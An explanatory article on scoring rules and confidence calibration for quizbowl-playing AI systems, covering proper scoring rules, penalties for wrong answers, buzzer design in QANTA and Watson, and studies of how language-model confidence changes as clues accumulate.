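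Scores near the middle of the scale are also hard to interpret. A model that always reports zero confidence has a weighted average of 0 and a CalScore of 0.5, whatever it guesses. That is better than Model A's score and the best model score in the GRACE study, which was 0.588.

### Which rules reward honest confidence

A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence. CalScore is not proper. Suppose a guess has a probability $p$ of being right and the model reports a confidence of $c$. The clue's expected contribution to the weighted sum is

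$$(1-h)\bigl(pc-(1-p)c\bigr)=(1-h)(2p-1)c$$

Since this is linear in $c$, the best report is always at one end of the scale. If the model is 60 percent sure, an honest report contributes $0.12(1-h)$ and a report of 100 percent contributes $0.2(1-h)$. A model that is less than 50 percent sure should report 0.

Under the curve in the appendix, exaggerating confidence still raises the expected score for any guess that is at least 56 percent likely to be right. The curve's steepest slope is only about 1.27 times its shallowest, whereas a guess that is 60 percent likely to be right is right 1.5 times as often as it is wrong.

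Model B could improve its CalScore from 0.47 to 0.37 by reporting confidences of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Its guesses would be no better, and the new confidences would no longer distinguish a guess it is 60 percent sure of from one it is 95 percent sure of. A player needs to know that difference when deciding whether to wait.

A small change to the Brier score keeps CalScore's emphasis on early clues without rewarding exaggeration. Let $g_t$ be 0 for a wrong guess, as in the ordinary Brier score, and weight each clue by $w_t=1-h_t$:

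$$\frac{\sum_t w_t(c_t-g_t)^2}{\sum_t w_t}$$

For one clue, the expected penalty before dividing by the total weight is

$$w\bigl[p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\bigr]=w\bigl[(c-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]$$

Only $(c-p)^2$ depends on the report, and it is smallest when $c=p$. A model that is 60 percent sure has an expected penalty of $0.24w$ if it reports 60 percent and $0.4w$ if it reports 100 percent. The weights can vary from clue to clue, as long as the model can't influence them. If scoring stopped when the model buzzed, for example, the model could use its confidence to choose which clues counted.

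The weighted Brier scores are 0.50 for Model A and 0.10 for Model B, compared with 0.33 and 0.08 without weights. The weights make Model A look worse because its biggest errors come on the first two clues.

Even a proper rule for confidence can reward useless guesses. A model that gives an obviously wrong answer to every question and reports zero confidence has a perfect Brier score. One solution is to add a point for each correct guess. The score for a clue is then $g-(c-g)^2$, where $g$ is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the reported confidence. If the guess has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected score is $p^2-(c-p)^2$. The model maximizes this by giving its most likely answer and reporting its true confidence. The position weights can still apply.

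QANTA's calibration measure for bonus questions has both problems. It is the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness, which is linear in confidence. For a guess with a 60 percent chance of being right, honestly reporting 60 percent gives an expected difference of 0.48, while reporting 100 percent lowers it to 0.40. The leaderboard appears to show one minus this difference, since the strongest systems have high values. One 2026 entry answered none of the bonus parts correctly but had a calibration of 100 percent because it gave every answer zero confidence.

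In an appendix, Sung and colleagues suggest another measure that treats confidence as the probability of buzzing at each clue. Model B then has a 52 percent chance of buzzing wrongly on one of the first two clues, because it honestly reported confidences of 0.2 and 0.4 in its wrong guesses. It would score better by reporting 0 until the third clue and then 1, so this measure isn't proper either.

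Tournament points, expected wins and the QANTA score require only a decision to buzz. If an experimenter converts a model's reported confidence into buzzes using the wrong threshold, these scores can reward misreporting. Suppose the model buzzes only when it reports confidence above 50 percent, and it is 40 percent sure at its last chance to interrupt. Buzzing would gain 1 point on average, so the model would score higher by reporting 51 percent.

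| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better score | Behaviour it can wrongly reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament points | −5 | 10 | Higher | Playing slow or weak opponents |
| Expected wins | 0 | 0.7 | Higher | Guessing early |
| QANTA expected score | −0.5 | 0.7 | Higher | Fitting decisions to the recorded opponents |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.08 | Lower | Giving bad guesses with zero confidence |
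| CalScore | 0.57 | 0.47 | Lower | Reporting only 0 or 100 percent |

All five rules rank Model B above Model A. Their rankings would be more likely to differ if one model was often right early but made more mistakes, while the other waited longer and was seldom wrong.

### Penalties in ordinary question answering

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The break-even confidence is therefore zero, and a model should always guess to maximize its score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on hard exam questions. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper reviews, only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little.

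Their remedy, which they describe in detail in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), is to tell the model how much a wrong answer costs. The question includes a confidence target $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With these payoffs, answering breaks even when confidence equals $t$. A target of 50 percent gives a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent gives 3, and 90 percent gives 9. A target of one third gives 0.5, which is the quizbowl penalty if a correct answer is scaled to earn 1 point.

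The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling them how their answers would be scored. o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini was ahead on accuracy alone, but with the quizbowl penalty it would have lost 17.8 points per hundred questions, while GPT-5-mini would have gained 5.6.

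Some current evaluations, such as the QANTA leaderboard, subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point to another example, the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They consider its 50 percent confidence threshold for answering better than rewarding every guess, but not right for every use. For example, a wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry.

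### Whether models respond to stated payoffs

Stating a penalty is useful only if models act on it. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that wrong answers carried no penalty and that it should give its best guess, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2 to 1.5 percent. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 percent under the same instructions.

They also tested four larger models in February 2026 with a penalty of 1 point. The table compares the models' average scores with and without the scoring rule in the question.

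| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when they knew the scoring rule. In all but one case, they also declined more questions as the confidence target rose. But they didn't become cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model had a negative average score, so each would have done better never answering.

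*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a weaker response. It varied the stated penalty and compared each decision with the best one given the model's own confidence. The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is reasonable because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be true. But the models also kept answering when the possible loss far outweighed the possible gain, and their scores became negative on two sets of difficult questions, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA.

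In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) also offered a reward for declining to answer. They asked GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA, a benchmark with many little-known facts. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which made answering worthwhile only when the model was more than 70 percent sure. They also asked the model to state its confidence, and included principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

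With the payoffs in the prompt, the model answered 56 percent of the questions and got 36 percent of those wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76 percent and got 43 percent of those wrong. Under the stated payoffs, it averaged about 0.34 points per question with them in the prompt and 0.20 without. Including the payoffs improved the score, but a model that declined every question would have averaged 0.4 points.

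With more extreme payoffs, the model withheld more of its errors when the reward for declining rose, but not when the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Zong and colleagues first raised the penalty from 1 point to 100, which should have raised the confidence the model needed to answer from 70 to more than 99 percent. Whenever the model declined, they asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld an error. It withheld 47 percent of its errors with the larger penalty and 48 percent with the smaller one. When they instead raised the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 points, it withheld 78 percent. It still gave 68 percent of the answers it would have got right, although no answer could earn more than 1 point.

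The phrasing of the payoffs might help explain why the studies disagree. Kalai and colleagues mainly described their rule as a reward for declining, the kind of payoff that had the larger effect on GPT-5 mini in the I-CALM study. But performance was similar in a small test that described the same rule as a penalty for errors, so phrasing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Reasoning effort may also matter, since Zong and colleagues set GPT-5 mini to its minimum effort, while Kalai and colleagues used default settings.

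*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which leading models made better choices when they worked in steps, first answering, then estimating their confidence, and then calculating the expected value. Training has had mixed results. In one experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning with the confidence target in the prompt did not adjust their decisions to that target. In another, a single model trained to handle many penalties responded only weakly to them, while models trained separately for each penalty did better when the penalty was high.

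An experimenter can also collect the model's confidence and apply the threshold outside the model. In the experiments with rising penalties, this improved the models' scores, so their confidence contained useful information they weren't using. A quiz program can use the same method to decide when to buzz, but its score then depends partly on the threshold the experimenter chose.

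## Separating knowing the answer from deciding to give it

Quiz programs used confidence thresholds in this way well before large language models. Rodriguez and colleagues split their 2019 system into a guesser, which proposes answers, and a buzzer, which decides whether to give the best one now. A researcher can then change only the buzzer, so any difference in the score comes from timing.

The answer to one test question was the clarinet. The first sentence described a solo in the overture to Verdi's *Luisa Miller*, and the second described a piece that opens with a movement called "The Perilous Shore". Three buzzers received the same guesses. One buzzed after the first four words, "This instrument plays the", and answered "bassoon". Another gave the same wrong answer partway through the second sentence. The third buzzed at the start of the third sentence, by which time the guesser had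 switched to the clarinet. Human players wrongly answered violin, oboe and flute, and the first correct human buzz came much later.

### How the guesser and the buzzer work

After each new word, the guesser scores and ranks about 25,000 possible answers, which are titles of Wikipedia pages. Rodriguez and colleagues built several guessers. One was a search engine that combined all past questions with the same answer into one document, then found the document that best matched the words so far. Others were neural networks, which learn from examples how words relate to answers. The researchers trained the networks on single sentences, because a network trained on whole questions tends to learn the easy clues at the end and ignore the hard ones.

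The most accurate guesser changed as more of the question was revealed. After the first sentence, a guesser built on Google's language model BERT answered 12.5 percent of the development questions correctly, compared with 9.5 percent for the search engine. After the whole question, the search engine led by 62.2 to 53.4 percent.

The buzzer doesn't read the question. At each word it receives a summary of the guesser's scores, which includes:

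- the scores of the top three guesses, with their average and spread
- the gaps between those scores
- how much the scores have changed since the previous word
- whether each of the top five guesses has moved up the ranking

The gaps between scores help because a top score of 0.40 means something different when the second guess has 0.38 than when it has 0.02. The changes over time show whether the guesser has settled on an answer. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a guesser that moves from the Hope Diamond to the dinosaur *Parasaurolophus* and then to the Tennis Court Oath. Its latest guess is probably unreliable, even if the score is high.

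To train the buzzer, the researchers labelled every word of each training question "buzz" if the guesser's top answer was correct at that point and "wait" if it wasn't. The buzzer learned to predict these labels as a number between 0 and 1, and in play it buzzed the first time the number exceeded 0.5. The buzzer only has to predict whether the current guess is right, which avoids the difficult calculation of what waiting is worth. However, it doesn't account for opponents or how helpful the next clue is likely to be.

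The researchers used 96,221 questions to train the guesser and a separate 16,706 to train the buzzer. A guesser usually does better on questions it was trained on, so a buzzer trained on those same questions would learn to rely on the guesser too much.

The cut-off of 0.5 treats a wrong buzz and a missed chance as equally bad. But if the opponent always answers correctly after a wrong buzz, buzzing with less than 60 percent confidence lowers a team's expected score relative to its opponent's. A higher cut-off might therefore have earned more points.

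### Why a fixed threshold failed

The simplest buzzer in the study buzzed as soon as the guesser's raw score passed a fixed threshold, which the researchers had tuned on separate questions. It did very badly, mainly because the scores were poorly calibrated. The guesser's scores add up to 1 across all the answers, so they look like probabilities, but the top guess's score was often higher than its chance of being right.

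Scores could also be much too low. After the first sentence of a question about turbulence, one neural guesser correctly ranked "turbulence" first but gave it a score of only 0.0113. A threshold low enough to accept that guess would also have accepted many wrong ones. The correct guess was also fragile, since replacing "phenomenon" with "event" changed the guesser's answer.

A threshold is also riskier in quizbowl than in a test with one decision per question, because the buzzer applies it after every word and a single misleading score is enough to lose the question. Suppose the top guess is wrong for the first 20 words, and at each word there is a 5 percent chance that its score triggers a buzz. If these chances were independent, the buzzer would avoid a wrong buzz only 36 percent of the time. Scores at neighbouring words are usually similar, so the real risk is lower.

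### One guesser with four buzzers

Rodriguez and colleagues compared the threshold with two trained buzzers, using the same neural guesser for all three. One was a feed-forward network, which processes each word's summary separately, and the other was a recurrent network, which also carries information forward from earlier words. For reference, they included a buzzer with perfect information about the guesser, which always buzzed at the stable correct point.

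| Buzzer | Correct decisions | Expected wins | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | not given | 0.013 | −9.98 |
| Feed-forward network | 84.0% | 0.272 | −2.31 |
| Recurrent network | 84.9% | 0.302 | −1.01 |
| Perfect knowledge of the guesser | 100% | 0.502 | 2.19 |

Expected wins estimate the chance of beating an average human player to the answer. The average score must also include the opponent's points, since a wrong buzz alone loses only 5. A system that never buzzed would average −10 against an opponent who answered every question correctly, and the threshold buzzer did about as badly.

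The guesses were identical in all four cases, so the difference between −9.98 and 2.19 comes entirely from when the system answered. The recurrent buzzer achieved about 60 percent of the expected wins possible with perfect timing. A researcher who tested only the threshold version might have concluded that the system knew almost nothing.

The two trained buzzers made the right decision at almost the same share of words, but their average scores differed by 1.3 points because some mistakes affect the score more than others. Waiting one word too long often does no harm, while buzzing with a wrong answer early in the question gives up every later chance to answer. The recurrent buzzer was less prone to early mistakes. It also made fewer wrong buzzes on questions the system couldn't have won because the human opponent answered before the guesser found the right answer.

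This experiment still did not fully separate timing from knowledge. The buzzer relied entirely on the guesser's scores, so more informative scores would have made good timing easier. The reference buzzer also had access to whether each guess was correct, which no real buzzer could have, and this accounts for part of the gap between 0.302 and 0.502.

The comparison between buzzers is more reliable than the absolute figures. Elsewhere in the paper, a guesser of the same type has expected wins of only 0.276 on development questions, even with perfect buzzing, which is lower than the recurrent buzzer's result in the table. The paper doesn't explain why.

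These results also predate the use of large language models in quizbowl. The 2019 guessers chose from a fixed list of answers and had little ability to reason about a clue. A current model can write any answer and state its confidence in words, so it may not make the same timing errors. The method of holding the guesser fixed while comparing buzzers still applies.

### Why a threshold worked for Watson

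IBM's Watson also had separate components for finding answers and deciding whether to give them. Its fixed confidence threshold of about 50 percent worked well on *Jeopardy!* Watson's confidence was fairly accurate around that level, and it judged only complete clues, not dozens of incomplete versions of each one.

*Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* explains how opponents affect the best threshold. Let $G$ be the increase in a player's chance of winning the game after a correct answer, and let $N$ be the change if the player stays silent. $N$ is usually negative because an opponent may answer instead. A wrong answer costs about $G$ and also gives the opponents their chance, so its total effect is about $N-G$. At confidence $c$, buzzing is better than silence when

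$$cG+(1-c)(N-G)\ge N,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c\ge\frac{G}{2G-N}$$

For a 1,000-dollar clue early in the game, simulations with average contestants gave $G$ as 3.25 percentage points and $N$ as −0.86. The threshold is then 44 percent. If the opponents posed no threat, $N$ would be zero and the threshold would be 50 percent.

In the same simulations, the threshold rose to about 67 percent after one opponent answered wrongly and 78 percent after two. Contestants tend to miss the same clues, so another player's mistake suggests that the clue is harder than it seemed. A quizbowl player also has reason to be more careful after an opponent interrupts with a wrong answer, but mainly because the opposing team can no longer answer and easier clues are still to come.

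Refining the buzzing threshold made little difference to Watson's results. IBM's engineers guessed that their special calculations for buzzing near the end of a game raised its chance of winning by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Better betting on Daily Doubles, the clues on which one contestant bets, added more than 6 points. Watson's threshold was already reasonable before it was refined, whereas the quizbowl experiment started from one that hardly worked.

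They also found it hard to tell when human contestants had made a mistake on the buzzer, because on *Jeopardy!* someone who decides not to buzz looks the same as someone who buzzes too late.

### Learning from human buzzes

Online quizbowl leaves a clearer record, because the software saves the exact word at which a player buzzes in. Boyd-Graber, Satinoff and colleagues built a practice website and collected tens of thousands of these buzzes for *Besting the Quiz Master* (2012), the first study of computers playing quizbowl one word at a time.

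The point at which people buzzed gave clues about which words were informative, and the researchers used these records to improve a program that guessed answers. They also used the records to train a system to decide when to answer, treating this as a series of choices between buzzing and waiting, much as Rodriguez and colleagues later did. This system outperformed simpler buzzing rules and most of the human players.

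*What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) recounts that the website was online for only two weeks, but players liked it enough to build their own version from its open-source code. By the time of the 2019 comparison, 89,477 people had played 5.1 million times on that version. Rodriguez and colleagues kept only each player's first attempt at a question and removed anyone who had played fewer than 20 questions. In the remaining 3.9 million records, players buzzed on average about 65 percent of the way through a question and answered correctly about 60 percent of the time.

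Each record contains the player's guess, the word at which they buzzed and whether they were right. In one record from October 2015, a player buzzed at the 47th word of a question about a huntress in Greek myth and typed "atlanta", which the site accepted as "Atalanta". To beat this player in a simulated match, a program has to answer correctly before word 47.

The simulation's result is less certain when the program buzzes first and is wrong. The player would have heard the rest of the question, but the record doesn't show what they would have answered. Rodriguez and colleagues assume the player would have answered correctly, since skilled players nearly always know the answer by the end. Against weaker players, this assumption makes a wrong buzz look worse than it would be.

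The averages also hide different styles of play. In earlier records from 3,610 players, He and colleagues found two clear groups. Aggressive players buzzed early, with widely varying accuracy, while cautious players buzzed late and were right more often.

Their 2016 study showed that a program could exploit such differences. With the same guesser, the program that ignored opponents averaged 0.80 points per question, and the best basic version that used the opponent's record averaged 1.29. A third program, which learned from the points it won and lost in simulated games but had no information about the player it was facing, averaged 0.95.

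The program that averaged 1.29 contained three small networks that could each learn a response to a different kind of opponent, and it combined their outputs according to the record. A simpler network with the same information averaged 1.04, but its average rose to 1.34 when the researchers also trained it to predict when the opponent would buzz.

The gain per question was largest against cautious players, although the three-network program missed more chances to beat them (10 percent) than the program that ignored opponents (7 percent). But cautious players were rare in the test games. About two thirds of the total improvement came from the much larger group who usually buzzed in the second quarter of the question, against whom the average score rose from 1.48 to 1.92 points.

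### Exhibition matches from 2015 to 2019

The researchers also had their system, QANTA, play a live match against strong human players at the American high school championship in Chicago in May 2015. It led 65–0 after five tossups, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Professor's Quiz Bowl robot goes head-to-head with humans* (2015). University of Maryland's *Question* (2015) reports that it was still ahead before the last question, but the humans caught up and the match ended 200–200. The software could not handle a tie, so it shut down instead of playing a tiebreaker.

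That October, QANTA beat the *Jeopardy!* champion Ken Jennings by 300 to 160, according to the University of Maryland's computing institute, UMIACS (2015). At the 2016 high school championship, it lost by 145 to 345. In UMIACS's *UMD Computerized System Beats Human Quiz Bowl Team at Atlanta Exhibition* (2017), Jordan Boyd-Graber, one of QANTA's developers, partly blamed a technical fault. The system that generated guesses was not connected to the one that scored buzzes, so the buzzer's decisions were based on different guesses from the ones QANTA would give as answers.

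A redesigned version won 260 to 215 in 2017, using a search engine as its guesser and a recurrent network as its buzzer. Shi Feng, who had worked on the buzzer, still thought it had a lot of room for improvement.

In May 2019, four *Jeopardy!* champions beat QANTA by 190 to 160 at the University of Maryland. Carroll (2026), in the university magazine article *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, describes QANTA as at least as quick and accurate as the humans on straightforward facts. It had more trouble with questions that required connecting indirect clues. Roger Craig, one of the champions, guessed that his team would have won "maybe 60% of the time" if they had played repeatedly.

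If Craig was right, the computer would still win two matches in five, so one match is weak evidence of which side was better. Reliably distinguishing a team that wins 60 percent of its matches from one that wins half would take roughly 200 matches. The match was also close, and the computer would have won if it had taken two of the tossups that went to the humans.

Comparing question-answering systems precisely requires far more questions than a match contains. In a simulation by Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, separating two systems with 95 percent confidence took about 2,500 questions when every question helped to distinguish them, but 15,000 when three quarters of the questions were too easy or too hard, or contained errors. They argue that nearly every quizbowl question helps to distinguish players, because the stronger player can show an advantage at many points within it. But at about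 20 tossups per match, even 2,500 questions would fill 125 matches.

The matches also don't show whether QANTA's timing got better or worse, because its guesser, buzzer and opponents all changed between events. A better guesser can win more points even if the buzzer hasn't improved, and a buzzer that works well against cautious students may be too slow against champions. The final score leaves out the times when QANTA had the right answer but waited too long to give it. Finding those requires a log of its guess at each word, like the ones Rodriguez and colleagues used to compare their buzzers.

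## How model confidence changes as clues accumulate

A log of guesses records what a model would have answered at each word, but researchers also need the model's confidence to judge whether it should have answered. Unlike the 2019 guessers, large language models don't score a fixed list of answers, so researchers get confidence in other ways, which can give very different numbers for the same guess.

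### Ways to obtain a confidence

The answer to one GRACE tossup is the surname "Coltrane". Its first clue is that a musician with that name arranged excerpts from Stravinsky's *The Firebird*. A model might guess "Coltrane" after receiving only this clue.

The most direct method is to show the model its guess and ask how confident it is, from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, and an experimenter can tell the model to reason step by step before it gives the number. But the numbers are coarse. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) collected 13,056 probabilities from each of several models, and every model that wrote its probabilities as text used fewer than 100 different values.

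Another method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's output, and count how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 samples say "Coltrane", the confidence in that answer is 70 percent. This takes much more computing. It also measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100 percent.

A language model also assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it might write next. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "2" can serve as the confidence in option 2. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because the model may divide its probability between "Coltrane", "John Coltrane" and "Alice Coltrane". One solution is to show the model its guess, offer the options "A. True" and "B. False", and use the probability of "A" as the confidence in that guess.

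Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proposed a variation on this truth question in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*. Their sufficiency question is whether the information so far is enough to conclude that the answer is exactly "Coltrane". The model should choose "no" if other answers still fit, even if its guess is right.

A player who gives *The Magic Flute* and *Turandot* 50 percent each should answer the truth question with 50 percent and the sufficiency question with a number close to zero. The break-even confidence in a tossup is one third, so a buzzer that treated the sufficiency answer as the chance of being right would sometimes wait when it should buzz.

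### Calibration at each stage

Zhang and colleagues compared stated numbers, with and without step-by-step reasoning, against repeated samples, the truth question and the sufficiency question. They used four open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them are usually more capable.

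Two of the four datasets, GRACE and TrickMe, contain quiz questions, and TrickMe's writers designed theirs to mislead computers. The other two, 20Q and GUESS, contain guessing games. In 20Q, the clues are answers to yes-or-no questions about something such as a television. In GUESS, the answer is a city. In one game the answer is Bogor in Indonesia, and the first four clues are that the city is in Asia, is inland, has a tropical climate and is in Southeast Asia.

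To create the games, one language model gave clues and another guessed, until the guess was right and the guesser judged that no other answer fitted. The researchers discarded games that never reached this point. The four test models then read the finished games one clue at a time and guessed after each one, so their guesses did not affect which clues came next.

Ordinary expected calibration error ignores the order of the clues. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the guesses by the share of the clues seen, not by confidence. For each of $B$ stages, their measure compares the average confidence with the share of correct guesses:

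$$\text{InfoECE}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Kendall's tau was used to measure whether confidence rises during a game. Tau is the number of pairs of turns in which the later turn has higher confidence, minus the number in which it has lower confidence, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if confidence rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step.

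If each clue counts as a stage, Model A from the scoring example has an InfoECE of 0.41 and a tau of 0.4, while Model B has an InfoECE of 0.25 and a tau of 1. Tau doesn't measure the size of the changes, so a model whose confidence rose steadily from 95 to 99 percent would also have a tau of 1.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B on the city game and GRACE, with both measures multiplied by 100.

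| Method | City game, InfoECE | City game, tau | GRACE, InfoECE | GRACE, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 65.5 | 16.9 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
| Stated number after reasoning | 70.2 | 18.2 | 96.0 | 61.3 |
| Repeated samples | 56.9 | 2.6 | 15.9 | 41.4 |
| Truth question | 80.0 | 3.3 | 37.0 | 58.9 |
| Sufficiency question | 5.3 | 81.5 | 11.5 | 66.9 |

The reported error of 96.0 is probably a misprint. The model's guesses on GRACE were right 48 percent of the time on average. For an error that large, the model at every stage would have to be either almost always right with confidence near zero or almost always wrong with confidence near 100 percent.

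In the city game, the error was 5.27 for the sufficiency question and above 65 for stated confidence. The sufficiency question suits this game because a correct guess is mostly luck until the clues have ruled out the other cities. The question was less dominant elsewhere. Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, it had the lowest error in nine, repeated samples in five and the truth question in two.

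Even the best method was often worse than always reporting zero confidence, which would give an InfoECE roughly equal to the model's average accuracy. For Llama 3.1 70B on the city game, that is about 19, and only the sufficiency question had a lower error. For the other three models, no method did better than zero confidence would have. Their average accuracy on the game was between 13 and 16 percent, but their lowest errors were between 27 and 35.

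The paper's appendix seems to have swapped the two Llama models' sufficiency errors on this game, listing 34.70 for the larger model and 3.82 for the smaller. The main results are more plausible because the larger model's confidence was closer to its accuracy in a related experiment on the same game, which compared confidence before and after a hint. The larger model's average sufficiency confidence before the hint was 14 percent, and its average accuracy was 19 percent. The smaller model's average confidence was 44 percent, and its average accuracy was 15 percent.

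Like ordinary expected calibration error, InfoECE doesn't show whether confidence separates right guesses from wrong ones. A model can get a perfect score by giving every guess a confidence equal to the average accuracy at that stage.

### Clues without information

Confidence could rise during a game simply because the conversation is getting longer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real hint with an exchange that fits every answer, such as "Does the city contain buildings?" and "Yes". They compared the model's confidence before the hint, after the real hint and after its replacement.

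In the city game, some models became much more confident after the empty hint. With the truth question, Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence rose from 74 to 85 percent, slightly more than after a real hint. Qwen 2.5 72B's rose from 52 to 67 percent, although a real hint raised it to 81.

With the sufficiency question, Llama 3.1 70B's confidence rose from 14 to 28 percent after a real hint and fell from 14 to 3 percent after an empty one. Zhang and colleagues count this fall in the method's favour because it shows that the model was not responding to length alone. But every city contains buildings, so the empty hint should have left the probabilities unchanged. The 11-point drop is also an error, though it would make a quiz player buzz too late rather than too early.

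The method didn't always distinguish empty hints from real ones. Qwen 2.5 72B's sufficiency confidence fell by 12 points after an empty hint and by 13 after a real one.

Across the 40 combinations of five methods, four models and the two guessing games, confidence changed significantly in 27 after a real hint and in 18 after an empty one. Most of those 18 changes were decreases, so length alone did not generally raise confidence, though it did in some cases, especially with the truth question on the city game. When the researchers put the same clues into a single summary, accuracy hardly changed but confidence often did.

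### Whether confidence should always rise

A new clue can be a reason to become less confident. A player who is fairly sure the answer is *The Magic Flute* should become less sure if the next clue seems to describe *Turandot*. Zhang and colleagues, however, require a good method's confidence to rise steadily, reasoning that each clue adds information.

Probability theory gives a more exact requirement. Let $H$ be a fixed claim, such as "the answer is *The Magic Flute*". For a reasoner who updates correctly, the average probability after the next clue equals the probability now:

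$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(H\mid\text{next clue})\bigr]=P(H)$$

By the martingale property, a player's current confidence in an answer should equal the confidence they expect to have, on average, after the next clue. A player who expects to be more confident in *The Magic Flute* after the next clue, whatever it is, already has reason to be more confident now.

In the example with two operas at 50 percent each, the next clue identifies the right one with 90 percent reliability. The probability of *The Magic Flute* will either rise to 90 percent or fall to 10 percent. The player considers these equally likely, so the average is still 50 percent. A fall doesn't mean the player reasoned badly. A rise would not be justified if there were no chance of a fall.

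The probability of the true answer behaves differently. If the answer really is *The Magic Flute*, the clue will point to it nine times out of ten, and its average probability after the clue will be

$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, proved that new evidence never lowers, on average, the probability a Bayesian assigns to the true answer, and that it raises this average whenever the evidence is informative about that answer. But the probability itself can still fall most of the time. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a die is loaded. A loaded die would show a five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. If the die is loaded, there is an 80 percent chance that the first throw will not be a five, which lowers her probability to about 9.6 percent. A five raises it to about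 11.8 percent. Her average probability after one throw of a loaded die is therefore about 10.06 percent, slightly above her initial 10 percent.

Alice makes no mistakes, yet her tau on the true answer would be −1 in four cases out of five and 1 in the other, an average of −0.6. Tau counts rises and falls regardless of size, so even a perfect reasoner can have a negative score.

Zhang and colleagues also measured tau using each model's confidence in the true answer at every turn, whatever it had guessed, and most values were higher. With the sufficiency question on 20Q, for example, Llama 3.1 70B's tau rose from 48 to 92. They describe substantial gains for all methods, but there were exceptions, such as the same model's tau for stated confidence on the city game, which fell from 17 to −11.

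The researchers interpret the higher values as a sign that models can partly recognise when the clues fit the correct answer. This is reasonable, but any reasoner that learns from the clues should show some rise. The researchers also kept only games that ended with a correct and unique answer, which excludes many in which the clues continued to mislead.

The martingale property doesn't explain why tau should be higher for the true answer than for the current guess. An ideal reasoner's confidence in its current guess should also rise on average. The expected probability of any particular answer stays the same, but the reasoner can switch its guess when another answer becomes more likely. In the example with two operas, the player's confidence in their current guess always rises from 50 to 90 percent.

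Overconfidence in wrong guesses is a more likely explanation. In the test with empty hints, the models' average stated confidence on the city game was 69 to 88 percent before the hint, although on average fewer than a fifth of their guesses in that game were right. Confidence this high has little room to rise, and it should fall when a clue rules out the guess. Confidence in the true answer often starts lower because the model hasn't produced that answer yet. A useful control would track the probability of a fixed wrong answer, which should fall on average as clues arrive. If it rose as well, the model would be responding to something other than the evidence.

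Better tests allow confidence to fall but check whether it moves by the right amount. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) showed that an ideal reasoner's expected movement in belief equals its expected reduction in uncertainty, where movement is the squared change in probability and uncertainty is $p(1-p)$. In the opera example, going from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1 is a movement of 0.16, and uncertainty also falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. A model that repeatedly swung between high and low confidence without becoming more certain would fail this test, even if its confidence ended higher than it began.

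*Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which that belief will change. An ideal reasoner's starting belief would not predict this. If a model usually becomes more certain of whatever it already believed, it is probably favouring its earlier opinion over the evidence.

### Tests with exact answers and newer models

A simple task makes it possible to calculate what the confidence should have been at every step. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven open models up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one at a time, and recorded the probability each gave to heads on the next flip. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the correct probability after $t$ flips with $h$ heads is

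$$\frac{h+1}{t+2}$$

If all coin biases are equally likely at the start, for example, the chance of heads on the next flip is one third after three heads in ten flips. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with at most 70 billion parameters usually moved their estimates in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent and larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100 percent.

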